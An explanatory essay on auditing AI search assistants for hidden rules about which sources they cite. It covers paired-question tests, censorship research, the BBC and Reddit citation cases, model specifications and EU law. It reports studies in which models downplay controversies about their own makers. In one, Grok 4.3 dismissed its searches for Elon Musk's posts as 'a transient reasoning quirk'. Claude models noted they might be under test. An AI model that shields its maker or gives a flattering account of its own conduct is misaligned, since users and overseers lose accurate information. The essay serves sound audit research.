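The auditor writes each question once, with a gap for the name, and asks it about both companies. For example, the auditor asks "What health concerns have researchers raised about turf made by A?" and then asks the same question about B. The auditor can swap politicians or countries in the same way. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports on researchers who gave 10 commercial models seven requests for political criticism, such as a pamphlet or a limerick. For a user in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that penalise such criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Australian law can't explain the gap, because the user's location was the same for both groups of countries.

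Swapping the direction of a claim is trickier because "Is turf safe?" and "Is turf dangerous?" will often return different sources even without a source rule, as Leung and Urminsky's experiments with Google suggest. The auditor should therefore check whether the assistant contradicts one version more often than the other, and whether the evidence in the reference set justifies the difference.

Everything else should stay the same. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer's sources change for ordinary reasons. For 100 queries, the study collected Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results twice at the same moment, with the device and location either matched or different. It then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten that share eight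 sources score 8/12, or 0.67.

| Difference between the two runs | AI Overviews | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Location (Texas or New Jersey) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Gemini scored only 0.46 when it received the same question twice. Trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also reduced agreement between AI Overviews, from 0.69 for identical queries to 0.49 on a different measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The auditor should therefore keep the two questions identical except for the name, ask them at about the same time, and use the same type of device, place, language and account settings. Automated collection seems acceptable for Google, because automated results matched those from a signed-in browser about as well as they matched each other. Other products may treat signed-in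 users differently.

Each question also needs several runs, to show how often a source appears or disappears by chance. These repeats do not count as extra questions, so asking 20 questions five times each still gives an auditor 20 pairs to analyse. One simple approach is to count a critical source as present if it appears in at least three of the five answers.

The auditor should save the exact question, the full answer, every listed source, any search queries the product shows, and the date and settings. The auditor should also record refusals and missing AI answers. People who decide which sources are critical should work from copies with company names masked.

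### One hundred pairs

Suppose the auditor asks 100 such questions about each company. A critical source appears in 62 answers about A and 38 about B.

| | Critical source in B's answer | None in B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical source in A's answer** | 28 | 34 |
| **None in A's answer** | 10 | 28 |

As with matched documents, only the 44 unequal pairs, in which one answer had a critical source and the other didn't, are informative. If the name made no difference, about 22 of them should show the critical source only for A. The actual number is 34. McNemar's test measures how surprising this is:

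χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 10)² / 44 ≈ 13.1

Here b and c are the numbers of each kind of unequal pair. A result at least this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0003. An exact calculation, which treats the 44 pairs as coin tosses, gives 0.0004. The gap between the companies is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 36.

Even if the auditor asked about A twice, chance alone might produce 30 unequal pairs, but they should divide about evenly. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which would be false if 40 of the questions concerned the same lawsuit. Grossman and colleagues used the test on real searches to check whether particular websites appeared more often in AI answers than in ordinary results for the same queries.

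### When one company has more critics

The small p-value shows that the assistant's answers about A and B differ. But A may have attracted more criticism because it is larger or older, or because its turf is worse. An assistant that reported the evidence perfectly would then cite more criticism of A.

A reference set lets the auditor check. Suppose it contains criticism of A relevant to 90 of the questions and criticism of B relevant to only 55. The assistant then cited a critical source in 62 of 90 possible cases for A and 38 of 55 for B, which is 69% for both. The unequal pairs might break down like this:

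| Criticism in the reference set | Pairs | Critical source only for A | Critical source only for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of both companies | 50 | 11 | 9 |
| Of A only | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Of B only | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Of neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row is a fair comparison, and its split of 11 to 9 could easily have arisen by chance (p is about 0.8). Most of the original gap came from questions for which nobody had published relevant criticism of B. If the first row had instead split 20 to 2, p would have been about 0.0001, and a shortage of criticism could not have explained the difference.

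The correction leaves fewer pairs, which makes the estimate less precise. With 50 pairs and a split of 11 to 9, the confidence interval for the gap runs from −13 to +21 percentage points, so a moderate bias in B's favour is still possible. The auditor would need more questions on which both companies have faced criticism of similar quality.

### Models and their makers' controversies

A comparison of two companies also can't show whether an assistant is protecting B or being harsh on A. Adding more companies helps, as does asking models from different developers the same questions. Finke and Casper (2026) did both in *Corporate Loyalty*, which tested whether models downplay the controversies of the companies that made them. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers.

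The researchers used 206 negative news stories about Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most came from *The New York Times* and links on the technology site Hacker News, and outside experts and the researchers added others. Three models from each company, 21 in all, then responded to 25 prompts about the stories. For example, the prompts asked a model to summarize an article, assess its accuracy, or say whether it was a reason to boycott the company. All but one included the full article.

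Other models scored the content, tone and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it. The analysis then separated several influences on the average score:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × own + error

The variable "own" is +½ if the story concerns the model's maker and −½ if it doesn't, so θ is the extra favourability a company receives from its own models. Suppose Grok's answers score 0.4 points higher on stories about xAI than on other stories. If other companies' models also score 0.4 points higher on the xAI stories, those stories are probably milder, and Grok shows no partiality. If the other models score both groups of stories equally, all 0.4 points count towards θ.

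Finke and Casper rescaled θ so that 1 means a model gives the most favourable possible answers about its own company and the least favourable about all the others.

| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
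| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

On the original five-point scale, xAI's advantage is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's about 0.14. To test whether chance could produce such values, the researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times among comparable answers and recalculated θ each time. They also made the test stricter because they were testing seven companies. The first four results remained significant, with p below 0.00001.

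In one of the most extreme answers, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about Grok's searches for Elon Musk's posts. When asked what the user should do differently, Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk".

The estimates barely changed after adjusting for the possibility that models treat news from after their training ended as less reliable. A separate test found no sign that the judges favoured their own makers.

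The sample of stories is a more serious weakness. The automatic search found only 10 suitable stories about DeepSeek and 2 about Alibaba, so the researchers added 15 by hand. Each story appears in many answers, and the shuffling treats those answers as separate observations. If DeepSeek's models reacted unusually to a few particular stories, the confidence interval would understate the uncertainty about how they would treat new ones. This matters less for a company with dozens of stories.

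θ also doesn't show whether a model is too kind to its maker or too hard on everyone else, since either would raise it. Nor does it measure accuracy. A model that correctly pointed out a flaw in a story about its maker would look partial if models from other companies missed the flaw. Anthropic's models voiced doubts about whether a story was real in about 22% of their answers on Anthropic, compared with 9% on other companies. Some of those doubts may have been reasonable, but it is hard to see why stories about Anthropic should deserve more than twice as many.

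Finke and Casper offer three explanations and say that they can't distinguish between them with their data. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, such as by training on employees' writing, which could be unusually positive about the company. Or a model that can identify its maker may have developed the tendency without anyone steering it that way. Similar to the second explanation, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce answers that align with the state. One-sided training text can have this effect without any rule about sources.

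The newest model from each of the four partial companies was also the least partial, or tied for it. This is weak evidence of progress, because GPT-5.5 scored +0.031, almost the same as the much older GPT-4o at +0.032, and two of xAI's three models tied at +0.130. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models mentioned that they might be being tested.

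Finke and Casper pasted the articles into the prompts, so they tested how models answer, not which sources a search retrieves. xAI's high score therefore doesn't show that Grok's search hides criticism of xAI, and Google's low score doesn't show that its search products are unbiased. To test retrieval, an auditor would turn search on, ask about each controversy without supplying the article, and count the critical reports that came back. Betley and colleagues' experiment with job offers was closer to a retrieval test, because the models had to choose which research papers to list. Unlike Finke and Casper, they found no bias in OpenAI's models.

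### What audits of live products have found

Several teams have compared the sources of AI search products on a much larger scale. Most could see only the sources displayed with an answer, which may be a small part of what the system read.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* covers the most questions. It sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing, and recorded only the citations a user would see. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while Google and Bing showed 10.3. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% came only from the AI products and 38% from both groups.

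The AI products' citations were also slightly less concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every domain appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few domains receive nearly all the citations. Pooling the products makes the 37% hard to interpret, because Microsoft's Copilot supplied almost half of all the AI citations, while 82% of Grok's answers cited no website. The comparison also covered only the first page of ordinary results, so a domain on the second page counted as missing.

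For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through GPT-4o mini, with and without search, and through Google, recording its AI Overviews and ordinary results. They too saw only cited sources. GPT-4o mini's 100 most-cited domains overlapped by 25% with Google's top 100, while AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%. Social media made up 13.4% of the ordinary results, 8.5% of the AI Overviews' citations and 0.1% of GPT-4o mini's.

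The team then examined how much of each cited page appeared in the answer. They split 1,100 answers from each system into single factual statements, downloaded the cited pages, and used a language model to estimate how strongly each passage supported each statement. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points below the average for the pages cited in the same answer, and forums and social media scored 22.1 points below it. The team found no significant effect of tone in GPT-4o mini.

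An answer can therefore link to a critical page while using little of what it says, which a count of citations would miss. But this doesn't establish that Google filters out criticism. A negative tone isn't the same as opposition, since a page about a fatal disease will sound negative whatever position it takes. The team also examined length, tone and type of site separately, so some of the apparent effect of tone could come from negative pages being more often from forums or shorter, as very short pages scored 17.7 points below average.

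Concentration was much greater on Baidu, China's largest search company. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) submitted 500 matched queries in Chinese and English between June 20 and July 10, 2026. For Chinese queries, the Gini coefficient was 0.895 on Baidu and 0.500 on Google. The most-cited site received 27.1% of the references on Baidu and 6.6% on Google, and Baidu owned most of its leading sources. Li and colleagues counted Baidu's encyclopedia and its question-and-answer service as separate sites, so grouping sites by owner would make the largest share even higher.

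The two companies' Chinese answers had only 103 of 3,183 sites in common. Even so, the answers were fairly similar, with a median score of 0.813 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. As with Truth Social's version of Perplexity, different sources did not necessarily produce different answers. But this measure mainly reflects subject matter, so it could score "turf is safe" and "turf is unsafe" as similar. The software also processed only about the first hundred words of each answer. Li and colleagues recorded only the references visible on the page and searched from Milan, so users in China may see something different.

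Google's choice of whether to show an AI answer also affects which sources people see. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. They collected the displayed answers and links, not the pages Google had retrieved. The number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229, with France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba among those still without them. The share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%.

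Because the queries were identical, changes in what people ask can't explain this. Aral and colleagues attribute the jump on Covid to a policy change at Google and link it to an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2025. A deliberate restriction in 2024 is plausible, since half of other health queries already received AI answers. The link to the order is much weaker, because two snapshots a year apart can't date the change, and AI answers became more common on every topic over the same period.

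These audits produced conflicting results on whether AI search favours popular websites. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results did. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, although the difference for AI Overviews was only 1.3 percentage points. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that every AI product except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites. The studies used different queries, products and dates, so the answer probably depends on all three. A general claim about AI search in either direction is therefore not a reliable basis for judging a particular assistant.

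### Inferring a rule from outside

Censorship researchers have gone further and worked out individual rules without access to a company's systems. In *Missing Links*, Knockel, Kato and Dirks (2023), who work with the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested eight search platforms available in China and found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all results.

An empty page of results is ambiguous, because there may have been nothing to find. The team therefore wrote queries that must return something unless they are censored, which they call truisms. To test a phrase on Microsoft's Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the phrase. Pages containing "microsoft" certainly exist, so an empty result meant that the phrase had triggered censorship. For Baidu, they had to use a different query, which searched a large group of Chinese sites for pages without the phrase.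 Baidu blocked the search even though the query excluded the sensitive words.

Some rules let through only results from approved sources, such as government sites and state media. Knockel and colleagues call this soft censorship. It resembles hidden source selection in an AI assistant because the user sees a normal-looking page of results. To detect it, the researchers restricted the same queries to microsoft.com, a popular site unlikely to be on any list of approved sources. If an ordinary search returned results but the restricted one returned none, the phrase was subject to soft censorship.

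They then used further queries to isolate the exact words responsible, which prevents wrong explanations. For example, the social network Weibo restricted the English word "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. But when a journalist noticed the censorship in 2022, after a tense public exchange between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, it seemed clearly connected to Trudeau's Chinese nickname, which means "little potato".

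The number of rules was also a poor guide to their effect. Baidu had more than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results.

Truisms don't transfer directly to AI assistants, which rewrite queries and can answer from memory. An auditor could try something similar with a developer tool that restricts searches to chosen domains, allowing only the toxicologist's website. A question about another page on the site, such as one on lead paint, should retrieve that page. If it does, but the question about turf never retrieves page P, there may be a rule specific to the topic, or P may be missing from the index. If neither question retrieves its page, the whole site is probably unavailable. The consumer version of the assistant may have different filters, so this test would not settle what ordinary users receive.

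Researchers can occasionally see what a service retrieved but did not show. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chat services with search turned on. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in both forms of written Chinese, five times each. The services could block a question on arrival, during the search, after the search or while writing the answer. Kimi, for example, blocked the answer 121 times after fetching search results but before writing any of it. The links had already reached the user's computer, but the page did not display them.

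The repeats helped show what triggered each filter. Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival every time, as expected from a fixed list of forbidden questions or words. When a filter blocked a finished or half-finished answer, only 29 of 349 cases recurred in all five runs, because the filter reacted to what the model wrote, which varied between runs. So a rule can still be responsible when a source disappears only some of the time.

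### False alarms and misses

Low overlap between two products' results is a common false alarm, because results can differ widely even when neither company is hiding anything. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary Google results overlapped even less with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews.

A complete absence can also mislead, because publishers that seem to be blacklisted may have opted out themselves. In the same data, Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *Nature*, although Google's other two products each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had chosen to block the crawler setting that lets Gemini use their pages.

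False alarms also become more likely when an auditor tests many websites, companies or topics and reports only the striking results. Finke and Casper used the Holm–Bonferroni method to guard against this when testing seven companies. It multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. Google's p-value, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.34.

A small audit can easily miss a real rule. Suppose that ordinary variation makes a critical source appear only for A in 10% of pairs and only for B in another 10%, and that a rule protecting B raises the share for A only to 15%. The auditor would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rule with McNemar's test. With 100 pairs, the chance would be less than 20%.

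Measures of concentration can miss a blocked site. Suppose an assistant cites four websites 30 times each, giving a Gini coefficient of 0. If a rule then removes one site and the other three receive 40 citations each, the coefficient is still 0, because it is calculated only from the sites the assistant cites.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. An assistant might hide criticism of B on safety and criticism of A on price, leaving the totals equal. The auditor can guard against this by dividing the questions into topics before collecting any answers.

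A rule that treats both halves of a pair alike will also leave no gap between them. If companies A and B both advertise with the assistant's owner, and a rule hides criticism of every advertiser, swapping their names won't reveal it. Adding a company that doesn't advertise could expose the rule. The reference set could also expose it if the assistant used most of the favourable documents about A and B but hardly any of the critical ones.

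## Finding the cause of an omission and getting at the records

A paired audit can show that an assistant treats two companies differently, but not why. Suppose the toxicologist's page about turf never appears in an assistant's answers. The toxicologist may have blocked the assistant's crawler, or the assistant's owner may be protecting an advertiser. The parent asking about turf sees the same answer in both cases.

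### Seven causes and their signs

Most causes leave a pattern that an outsider can look for, although something else can usually produce a similar one.

| Cause | Sign that points to it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher blocking | The site's robots.txt file bars the assistant's crawler, and the whole site is missing on every topic | The provider blocking the site |
| Licensing | Partners appear more often than similar outlets without a deal, and the change matches a contract's start or end | Partners simply being larger or more relevant |
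| Changed index or search supplier | Many unrelated sites rise or fall on the same day, in every product that uses the supplier | A new ranking formula |
| Relevance ranking | The page comes back when the question uses its wording | A poorly rewritten query |
| Spam or safety filter | A whole type of site disappears, whatever its pages argue | A rule against a view that is common on such sites |
| Legal removal | The page is missing in one country but not in another | Ordinary local ranking |
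| Owner's interest | Criticism of the owner or its advertisers is missing, while equally good criticism of rivals appears | A shortage of good criticism of the owner |

Publisher blocking is the easiest cause to check. A website's robots.txt file is a public text file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Web archives often keep old copies, so an auditor can see whether a block began before the site disappeared from the assistant's answers. Licensing deals are harder to check because companies tend to announce them without publishing the terms.

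An owner's interest is the hardest cause to establish, partly because it can work through any of the others. For example, a company could adopt a strict spam filter because it removes a critic. Outside evidence can sometimes identify the mechanism, but finding the motive usually requires a document or a witness from inside the company.

### The BBC's absence from two assistants

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025. The BBC is Britain's most popular news outlet, but IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that it was missing from all of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. Perplexity used it in 36% of answers. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions, and 32 of those overviews (52.5%) used the BBC.

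Chance cannot explain why ChatGPT cited the BBC in none of its 100 answers. If it had cited the BBC in 36% of answers, as Perplexity did, the probability of that result would have been 0.64^100, or less than one in a billion billion. Irrelevance is also an unlikely explanation, since Google's AI Overviews used BBC pages for about half of the questions they answered.

The most useful comparison is between Gemini and AI Overviews, because Google runs both. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers could then opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but could not leave AI Overviews without losing visibility in Search. A publisher that wanted to keep its work out of AI but not lose search traffic would therefore disappear from Gemini and remain in AI Overviews, as the BBC did. If Google had wanted to exclude the BBC, it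 would have had no obvious reason to do so in only one product. The opt-out explanation also fits Grossman and colleagues' finding that the BBC had blocked Gemini.

The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler, yet 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers went to the BBC, more than to any other news source. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt, and that it has updated its agreements with outside crawlers so that they do too. A block therefore removes a site only if the AI company and all its suppliers obey it.

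The BBC's own block is the most likely reason ChatGPT didn't cite it, and IPPR also thinks OpenAI appears to be respecting the BBC's wishes. But OpenAI could have excluded the BBC independently, for example to avoid a legal threat like the one the BBC made against Perplexity in June 2025. The BBC could test this by lifting its block for a few weeks. If its pages then appeared in ChatGPT's answers, the block was probably the cause. If they stayed missing after OpenAI's crawler had visited the site, OpenAI or its supplier probably also had a rule excluding the BBC.

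Such an experiment is practical. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website so that its journalists could check the assistants' accuracy. The prompts used in that check asked the assistants to use BBC articles where possible, so a test of the block would need ordinary questions instead.

Licensing may explain part of the pattern. OpenAI pays *The Guardian* to use its journalism, and the paper appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. But it was also Gemini's top source, appearing in 53% of answers, so the OpenAI deal can't be the only reason. The BBC was absent from both tools' answers, so another large British outlet was likely to take its place.

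If the BBC's block is the cause, this is a case of suppression, but under a rule the publisher set. The evidence doesn't show that the omission steered anyone, because IPPR counted the links in the text of each answer and did not compare the answers' conclusions. Answers that drew on Reuters and *The Guardian* could have reached much the same conclusions as answers that drew on the BBC.

### Reddit's two falls

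Many more people have tried to explain the drops in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations, with less success. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that this share fell from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025, which took more than 10% off Reddit's stock price. In August 2026 the citation share fell again, from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%.

The figures come from optimisation firms, which help companies appear in AI answers. These firms generally track questions they choose themselves and can't see a random sample of users' conversations. They also profit when clients worry that citations are volatile. Their measures differ too. Stan Ventures reports that the 2025 fall was from nearly 60% to about 10%, apparently because it counts the share of sampled answers that cited Reddit, not Reddit's share of all citations.

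The best-known explanation for the 2025 drop is a change to Google's search. Around September 11, Google stopped supporting "num=100", a setting that let automated tools collect 100 results at once. If one of ChatGPT's search suppliers had relied on it, pages below the first 10 or 20 results would have disappeared from the candidate pool, possibly including many Reddit threads.

But the share of sampled answers citing Wikipedia fell at the same time, from above 55% to below 20%. Wikipedia's pages usually rank near the top of Google's results, so losing the lower results should have affected it less. Semrush, another optimisation firm, doubted that the setting could explain the size of Reddit's decline and suggested that ChatGPT had been deliberately changed to rebalance the sources it cited most. Such a change would better explain Wikipedia's fall, but so would a simple limit on how often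 ChatGPT could cite one site. Perplexity's citations changed only mildly, so the cause was probably specific to ChatGPT or its supplier.

A change in how ChatGPT writes search queries may have caused Reddit's share of its citations to start sliding in August 2026, but it doesn't explain the collapse that followed. Fernandez (2026), in *Reddit's ChatGPT citation share fell 86 percent*, reports that on August 8 the number of queries with the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website, rose 46-fold. Sending more searches directly to manufacturers' or official sites would plausibly leave fewer places for Reddit, and Reddit's share did begin to slide that day. But the share collapsed only on August 14, and the number of "site:" queries had stayed flat between those dates.

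Reddit probably hadn't shut out AI companies in general, because its citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode declined only gradually, according to Stacked Marketer's *Reddit’s ChatGPT citations almost disappear*. A dispute over Reddit's data licence with OpenAI remains possible. A complete withdrawal of the data should have brought Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations to zero, but the remaining citations don't rule one out, since the developer who tested OpenAI's domain filter found that blocked sites sometimes got through. Extra links to other sites can't plausibly explain the fall in Reddit's share, because ChatGPT would have had to cite about 7.4 times as many pages as before.

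Willison (2026) questioned ChatGPT and searched a collection of leaked system prompts for a new instruction discouraging the use of Reddit, but found none. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI hides its prompts and the change could have been in the ranking or a filter. ChatGPT might also have kept reading Reddit but stopped linking to it, in which case its answers may hardly have changed. Promptwatch, the firm that reported the fall in Reddit citations, calls the size of the fall provisional and can't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

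### Skew without intent

Klonick and DiResta argue that such changes matter even when nobody means any harm. They use the term "invisible source skew" for the way AI companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain and acquire gradually shape what people learn. Each decision, such as Google changing a search setting or OpenAI rebalancing its sources, makes technical or commercial sense, but together they can greatly reduce a major source's role in answers to hundreds of millions of people. Newspapers and libraries also chose what to include, but readers could usually see who had made the choice.

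A source can also remain available after its owner stops maintaining it. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appears not to have updated any article between April 24, 2026 and late August, when Klonick and DiResta were writing. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. By one independent estimate, AI systems had cited its pages about 356,000 times, with most of the citations coming from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If a major study of turf had come out in May, an assistant that relied on Grokipedia could have missed it even if no rule excluded the study.

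Klonick and DiResta's last example concerns training data. In August 2026, Google bid $10 million to win a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails. A healthy company would not sell such records, so what models learn about how businesses work may come disproportionately from businesses that failed. This bias is plausible but has not been shown, since the sale was not yet final and, as Klonick and DiResta acknowledge, nobody outside Google knows how the company would use the data.

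Their central claim is sound, because hiding the same studies changes a conclusion equally whatever the motive. But Reddit is a weaker example than they suggest. They describe the change as "a tweak to retrieval engineering" with no malign actor involved, but they also write that nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why it happened. Without a known cause, the example can't show whether a malign actor was involved.

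Their evidence also covers only sources, so someone would have to compare the answers to learn whether the conclusions changed too. With fewer Reddit threads, for example, an assistant's medical answers might become more accurate while its product recommendations became more favourable to manufacturers.

### When an exclusion is defensible

A provider might exclude personal websites when answering health questions, which would remove P. Whether the rule is defensible depends on its purpose, how evenly the provider applies it, what users know about it, and how much it changes the answers.

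The provider should be able to explain the purpose of a source-selection rule without mentioning which conclusion the rule favours. For example, it could explain a rule against personal websites by saying that they often make unchecked medical claims. Saying that the pages would annoy an advertiser fails this test. No neutral purpose explains why Grok's instruction singled out criticism of Musk and Trump.

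A filter meant to exclude personal websites should apply to all of them equally, even if its purpose is good. If it removes the toxicologist's blog but keeps turf installers' blogs, it is using some other criterion. An auditor can test for this by checking how the filter treats matched pages that differ mainly in the side they take.

Users also need a way to learn about the rule. A note under the answer that it excludes personal websites would let the parent look for them elsewhere. IPPR proposes standardised "nutrition labels" to show where AI news answers come from and what shapes them. These labels would be most useful if they also named important sources that are missing. Readers who saw only a list of the newspapers behind an answer about British politics would not learn that the assistant couldn't use the BBC.

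The effect on conclusions needs more careful judgement, because a good rule can improve an answer. Removing fabricated studies, for example, should change any conclusion that depended on them. But a provider should know roughly how much a rule changes conclusions, and should have stronger reasons and disclose the rule more prominently when the effect is larger. If the ban on personal websites changed the turf answer from "unclear" to "safe", mentioning the ban only on a help page would not be enough.

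By these standards, OpenAI's apparent compliance with the BBC's block is defensible, because a publisher may refuse to supply its work, but disclosure to users is weak. Favouring licensed partners is harder to defend. Paying a publisher for access is reasonable, but ranking it above a better source because of the payment resembles advertising. IPPR's researchers also warn that smaller and local publishers are less likely to get licensing deals.

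### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar a model, by default, from misleading users, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. They also forbid a model to steer people towards its own agenda, including by omitting viewpoints.

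Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to share relevant information by default. Other considerations can outweigh this, including the legitimate business reasons of an operator (a company that builds a product on Claude). The constitution is stricter about creating false impressions, which it counts as deception even when every statement is technically true.

Both documents let businesses set limits. Under the Model Spec, developers can narrow a model's task and keep their instructions confidential. The constitution tells Claude to follow an unusual restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. But operators may not turn Claude against its users, and Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why.

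Suppose a turf company builds a shopping assistant and tells it to discuss only the company's products. Under the constitution, Claude could decline to assess the health evidence and suggest that the parent look elsewhere, but if it knows about the other six studies, it should not present the four favourable ones as all the research. The Model Spec's default against misleading omissions points to a similar answer.

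These documents are of limited use for diagnosing an omission because they mostly govern how a model uses the information it has, not what a filter removes beforehand. A written aim is also not evidence of how a model behaves. Under the constitution, Claude is meant not to favour Anthropic, but studies by Betley and colleagues and by Finke and Casper both found that Claude models did.

### The records that would settle the cause

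In most disputed cases, the provider could identify the cause if it had kept the right records.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the instructions | Whether the developer told the model to avoid or prefer a source, and when |
| Block lists, with dates and reasons | Whether the site disappeared because of a publisher's request, a spam decision, a legal order or the provider's own choice |
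| Search queries | Whether rewriting made the page hard to find |
| Candidate pool, with ranks and scores | Whether the search returned the page, and how high |
| Filter decisions | Which rule removed the page before the model could read it |
| Documents read | Whether the model had the text but didn't use it |

Suppose OpenAI had kept all these records for the same question on August 7 and August 14, 2026. If Reddit's pages were missing from the August 14 candidate pool, investigators would look at the queries, the index and the search supplier. If the pages were in the pool but the model never read them, a filter or the ranking would have kept them out. If the model read them on both days but cited them only on August 7, the way it chose its links would have changed.

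If several components changed that week, OpenAI could rerun the question, restoring one old component at a time, to see which brought Reddit back. To learn the motive, an investigator would also need to know who approved the change and what reason they gave.

Much of this logging is already routine in software engineering. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* recommends that developers publish full retrieval logs through their programming interfaces, using an existing standard that covers the query, the ranking scores and the final citations. Each retrieved document would also have a permanent hash, a short code calculated from its text, so that anyone could compare the documents the model read with those it cited. Publishers could then check whether an AI company was complying with its licence.

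If the search supplier's index excludes P, an investigator would need the supplier's records as well.

Published instructions reveal less than any of this. A system prompt would typically cover at most three of the seven places where a rule could remove P: how the system rewrites queries, how it uses documents and which sources it cites. Rules about the index, the ranking, blocked domains and the number of documents are usually in code, settings or contracts. Outsiders also can't easily verify that a company uses the prompt it publishes. A dated archive of the instructions would help, especially if each answer included the version number of the instructions used to produce it.

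### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything, and the strongest is the risk of spam. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) describes communications professionals who already try to influence what AI systems tell people about their brands. If these professionals knew the exact ranking weights and filter thresholds, they could design pages to satisfy them, and so could fraudsters.

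Privacy is another reason, because search logs can reveal people's illnesses, locations and political interests. Removing names does not always prevent this, since an assistant may add details from a user's saved memories to its queries. Providers also regard their ranking methods as trade secrets, and their contracts with publishers and search suppliers may be confidential.

These reasons apply to some records more than others. Privacy justifies withholding users' queries but not a list of blocked newspapers. The risk of spam justifies keeping a filter's thresholds secret, but a provider could still disclose that it excludes personal websites from health answers, which would tell competitors little of value. For more sensitive records, a provider can give access to an auditor or regulator who must keep them confidential.

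### What EU law will require of ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses this kind of confidential access. The act sets extra rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had included only Google Search and Bing. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026.

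The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline, so none of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. In the table, August 31 is also the assumed notification date.

| Latest date | What is due |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | OpenAI's first risk assessment |
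| End of December 2027 | The first independent audit report |
| End of March 2028 | Publication of the risk assessment's results and the audit report, if the auditor takes the full year |

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires OpenAI to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service and related systems, including negative effects on consumer protection and on "the freedom and pluralism of the media". The text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* also lists effects on elections, civic discourse and public health, and requires the company to consider how its algorithms influence these risks. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must also take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks and keep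 the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years.

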